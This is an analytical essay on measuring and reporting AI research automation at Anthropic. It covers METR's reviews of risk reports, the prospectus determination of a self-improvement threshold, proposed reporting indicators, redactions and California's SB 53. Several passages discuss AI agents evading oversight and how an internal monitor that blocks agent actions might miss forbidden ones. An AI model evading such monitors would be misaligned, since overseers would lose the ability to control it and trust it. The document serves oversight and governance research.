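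Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but less confidently, because its models had mastered the best task-based tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi observes that the company also replaced simple definitions of the thresholds with more specific ones.

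In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Brinsa reports that one of the private report's indicators was 1.97, and that METR suggested "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public report's "less than two". That is hard to dispute, because nobody can measure a speed-up precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2.

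Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and successive versions of its prospectus changed quickly:

- On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* notes that it had not yet designated any current model as exceeding it.
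- On 10 November it announced its determination that it had met the threshold, and dropped the statement about current models.

The day before that determination, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, the company said it didn't consider Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the doubling concerns the pace of progress across a series of models, and under the policy Anthropic may "observe or expect" it. If the pace were now 1.8 times the baseline and the company expected it to reach 2.3 after two more models, the company could meet the threshold even though its newest model hadn't. The prospectus says the determination is "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

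Acting on forecasts is sensible, since by the time a doubling shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already over. But outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecast, because Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. According to Zinner, Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing material that included forecasts for future models. Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, had already concluded from METR's assessment and the text of the policy that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

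The effect of the determination is less clear. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and the company said it was still "evaluating the implications". McCandlish had promised on 5 November that a coming report would cover where Anthropic stands against its policy and what new safety steps it is taking. The company also told investors that it doesn't currently expect to be able to safely let Claude design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it is considering changing the policy to preserve human control.

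### What to collect, and who would see it

Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want governments to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to both governments and outside auditors. The indicators cover the pace of progress, AI's share of the work, how a company decides to widen its internal use of a model, where AI influences high-stakes research decisions, who oversees it, and incidents involving internal systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, the March 2026 paper that proposes tracking capital's share of research spending, also recommends recording how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert oversight.

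Chan and colleagues leave the timetable open. Suitable intervals might be:

| What a company would report | What it helps to judge | When |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and completion dates of all models, including unreleased ones | Whether progress is speeding up | As each model is finished |
| AI's share of research, researchers' use of time, and uplift from controlled comparisons | How far automation has gone | Every three months |
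| Spending on staff, experiments and AI researchers | Whether progress could sustain itself | Every three months |
| Rules for internal use, and AI's part in major decisions | Whether people are still in control | Whenever they change |
| Agents that evade oversight | Whether the safeguards work | Within days |

Fixed reporting intervals become less useful as progress speeds up. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If progress were twice as fast, a six-month gap would contain a year of progress at the ordinary rate, and if it were five times as fast, two and a half years. A regulator could instead require a report after every five-point gain on a capability index. Reports would then be due about every four and a half months at 13.6 points a year, Anthropic's old rate on its own index, and about every ten weeks at 26 points a year.

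Some of the data needed for this tracking is already public. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automatic monitor checked their actions in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. In one week of July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D went to safety work. The company has urged other laboratories to publish comparable figures regularly.

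A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Inspectors could find out which by planting forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor blocks. If it blocked 150 out of 200, it would be missing a quarter of them. If the planted actions were typical and every block was justified, 20,000 blocks would imply that roughly 7,000 other forbidden actions went through.

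Auditors could see all the data, governments the standard figures and incident reports, and the public a summary. Chan and colleagues suggest that auditors might work inside companies, much as American nuclear regulators station resident inspectors at power plants. They would apply the strictest rules only to companies with the most capable systems, and they warn that a government could misuse such powers to slow every company except one it favours.

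A pilot by METR has shown that outsiders can inspect several companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR said that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of them had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

### Interviews with researchers

The 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 disagreed about red lines, meaning limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments, but almost all favoured measures based on transparency. One said the difficulty with red lines is that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. A benchmark score is easy to verify, but an AI could pass the benchmark without being able to start an intelligence explosion. "Autonomous self-improvement"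 is closer to the danger, but it is hard to tell when a system has achieved it.

Some milestones the researchers named have arguably been reached since then. One researcher suggested watching for a tenfold uplift to AI researchers. Cotra estimates about that much at Anthropic, whose staff report more. Others wanted demonstrations such as an AI discovering a new algorithm or training a model by itself, and AlphaEvolve and GPT-5.6 Sol have done at least limited versions of both. None of this has settled whether an explosion is coming. One interviewee had warned that the world might reach any threshold set for the near term and find it "not that big of a deal".

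Of the 20 interviewees who clearly answered the question, half expected companies to keep models that could do AI research to themselves, while a fifth expected a public release. (The figure in the paper's abstract is higher, with 17 of all 25 interviewees expecting companies to increasingly reserve their most capable models for internal use.) The most common reason given for keeping the models internal was that a release would help competitors. Ten interviewees said that chips used to serve customers can't be used for research. But ten mentioned financial pressure to release the models, since companies that need billions from investors have to show growing revenue.

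Events so far support both sides. Anthropic keeps selling new models, but The Indian Express reports that much of the recent acceleration comes from models it hasn't released. Two of the interviewees thought a decision to keep models internal would itself be a milestone worth watching for. Outsiders can't do that unless companies report how far their best internal model is ahead of their best public one.

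### Grading and gaming

Self-assessment caused the problems with the February survey, and an outside reviewer corrected some of them. But the reviewers worked on terms that Anthropic set. The company could have vetoed METR's entire May review, though it redacted nothing. It could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of a different part of the August report. Those reviewers saw only the internal version of the report and expect different terms in future. METR had much wider access for the November assessment, and could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

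METR also depends on the companies it assesses for access and free use of their models, and an evaluator that criticised a company too harshly might not be invited back. A legal right of access would remove that worry, as would having several evaluators, provided the company couldn't choose among them.

Measures also become less useful once people have a reason to influence them. If the public judged companies by the share of code that AI writes, managers could raise it by telling staff to have agents write even trivial changes. A threshold gives companies the opposite incentive, to stay just below it. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ran from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable analyses, so a company that wanted a figure under 2 could probably find a respectable method that produced one. Setting the method in advance would help. Auditors could also keep some tests secret so that nobody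 can tune a model to them.

### The dispute over redactions

Anthropic said it redacted METR's November assessment to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish called the redaction a trade-off but thought it was the right decision, because helping rivals go faster would increase the risks METR worries about.

This is a good argument for hiding methods. If Anthropic has found a way to make its agents much better at research, a public description could speed up every competitor within months. The harm would depend on what rivals already know, and the similar bend in OpenAI's data suggests that they may have found some of the same methods. The argument is weaker for hiding forecasts and overall rates of progress, because competitors would learn little from them about how to make the same progress. Publishing them might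 still encourage competitors to spend more, but Anthropic had already said publicly that it expects to double its pace.

The company also has a commercial interest in secrecy, as McCandlish acknowledged, and a strong interest in how investors see it. At the time of the determination, it was preparing a share sale of up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). These interests don't make the safety argument wrong, but they are a reason not to leave the decision about what to redact entirely to the company.

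Outside checks are needed, since METR caught the miscounted survey answer only because it saw more than the public did. A second group of evaluators could examine the redacted evidence and publish only whether they agree with METR's conclusions, which would reveal almost nothing to rivals. Anthropic could also release the evidence once the methods were out of date, but the delay would have to be short, because evidence of an acceleration is of little use to the public a year late.

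### What the law requires

Chan and colleagues conclude that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover the internal use of AI for AI R&D or don't specify which indicators to report. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send summaries of their assessments of those internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The public has no right to see these summaries, and the law doesn't require developers to report how much uplift AI provides, what share of research it does or how fast progress is. If the pace of progress doubled, a company wouldn't have to report it as a safety incident.

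The law also leaves much of a framework's content to the company. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. If he is right, a company could fully comply with its own framework while handing more and more of its research to AI.

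New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to assess and report serious risks, but these duties apply mainly to models on the European market, and it is arguable whether they cover a model that a company uses only internally. A federal law could replace much of what the states require. According to Calvin, a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law.

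Companies that offer shares to the American public must disclose the main risks to investors. Anthropic used the risk section of its prospectus to announce its determination of 10 November that it had met its threshold. Once its shares trade, it will have to update this disclosure, but only where the information matters to shareholders. A company that stays private has no comparable duty.
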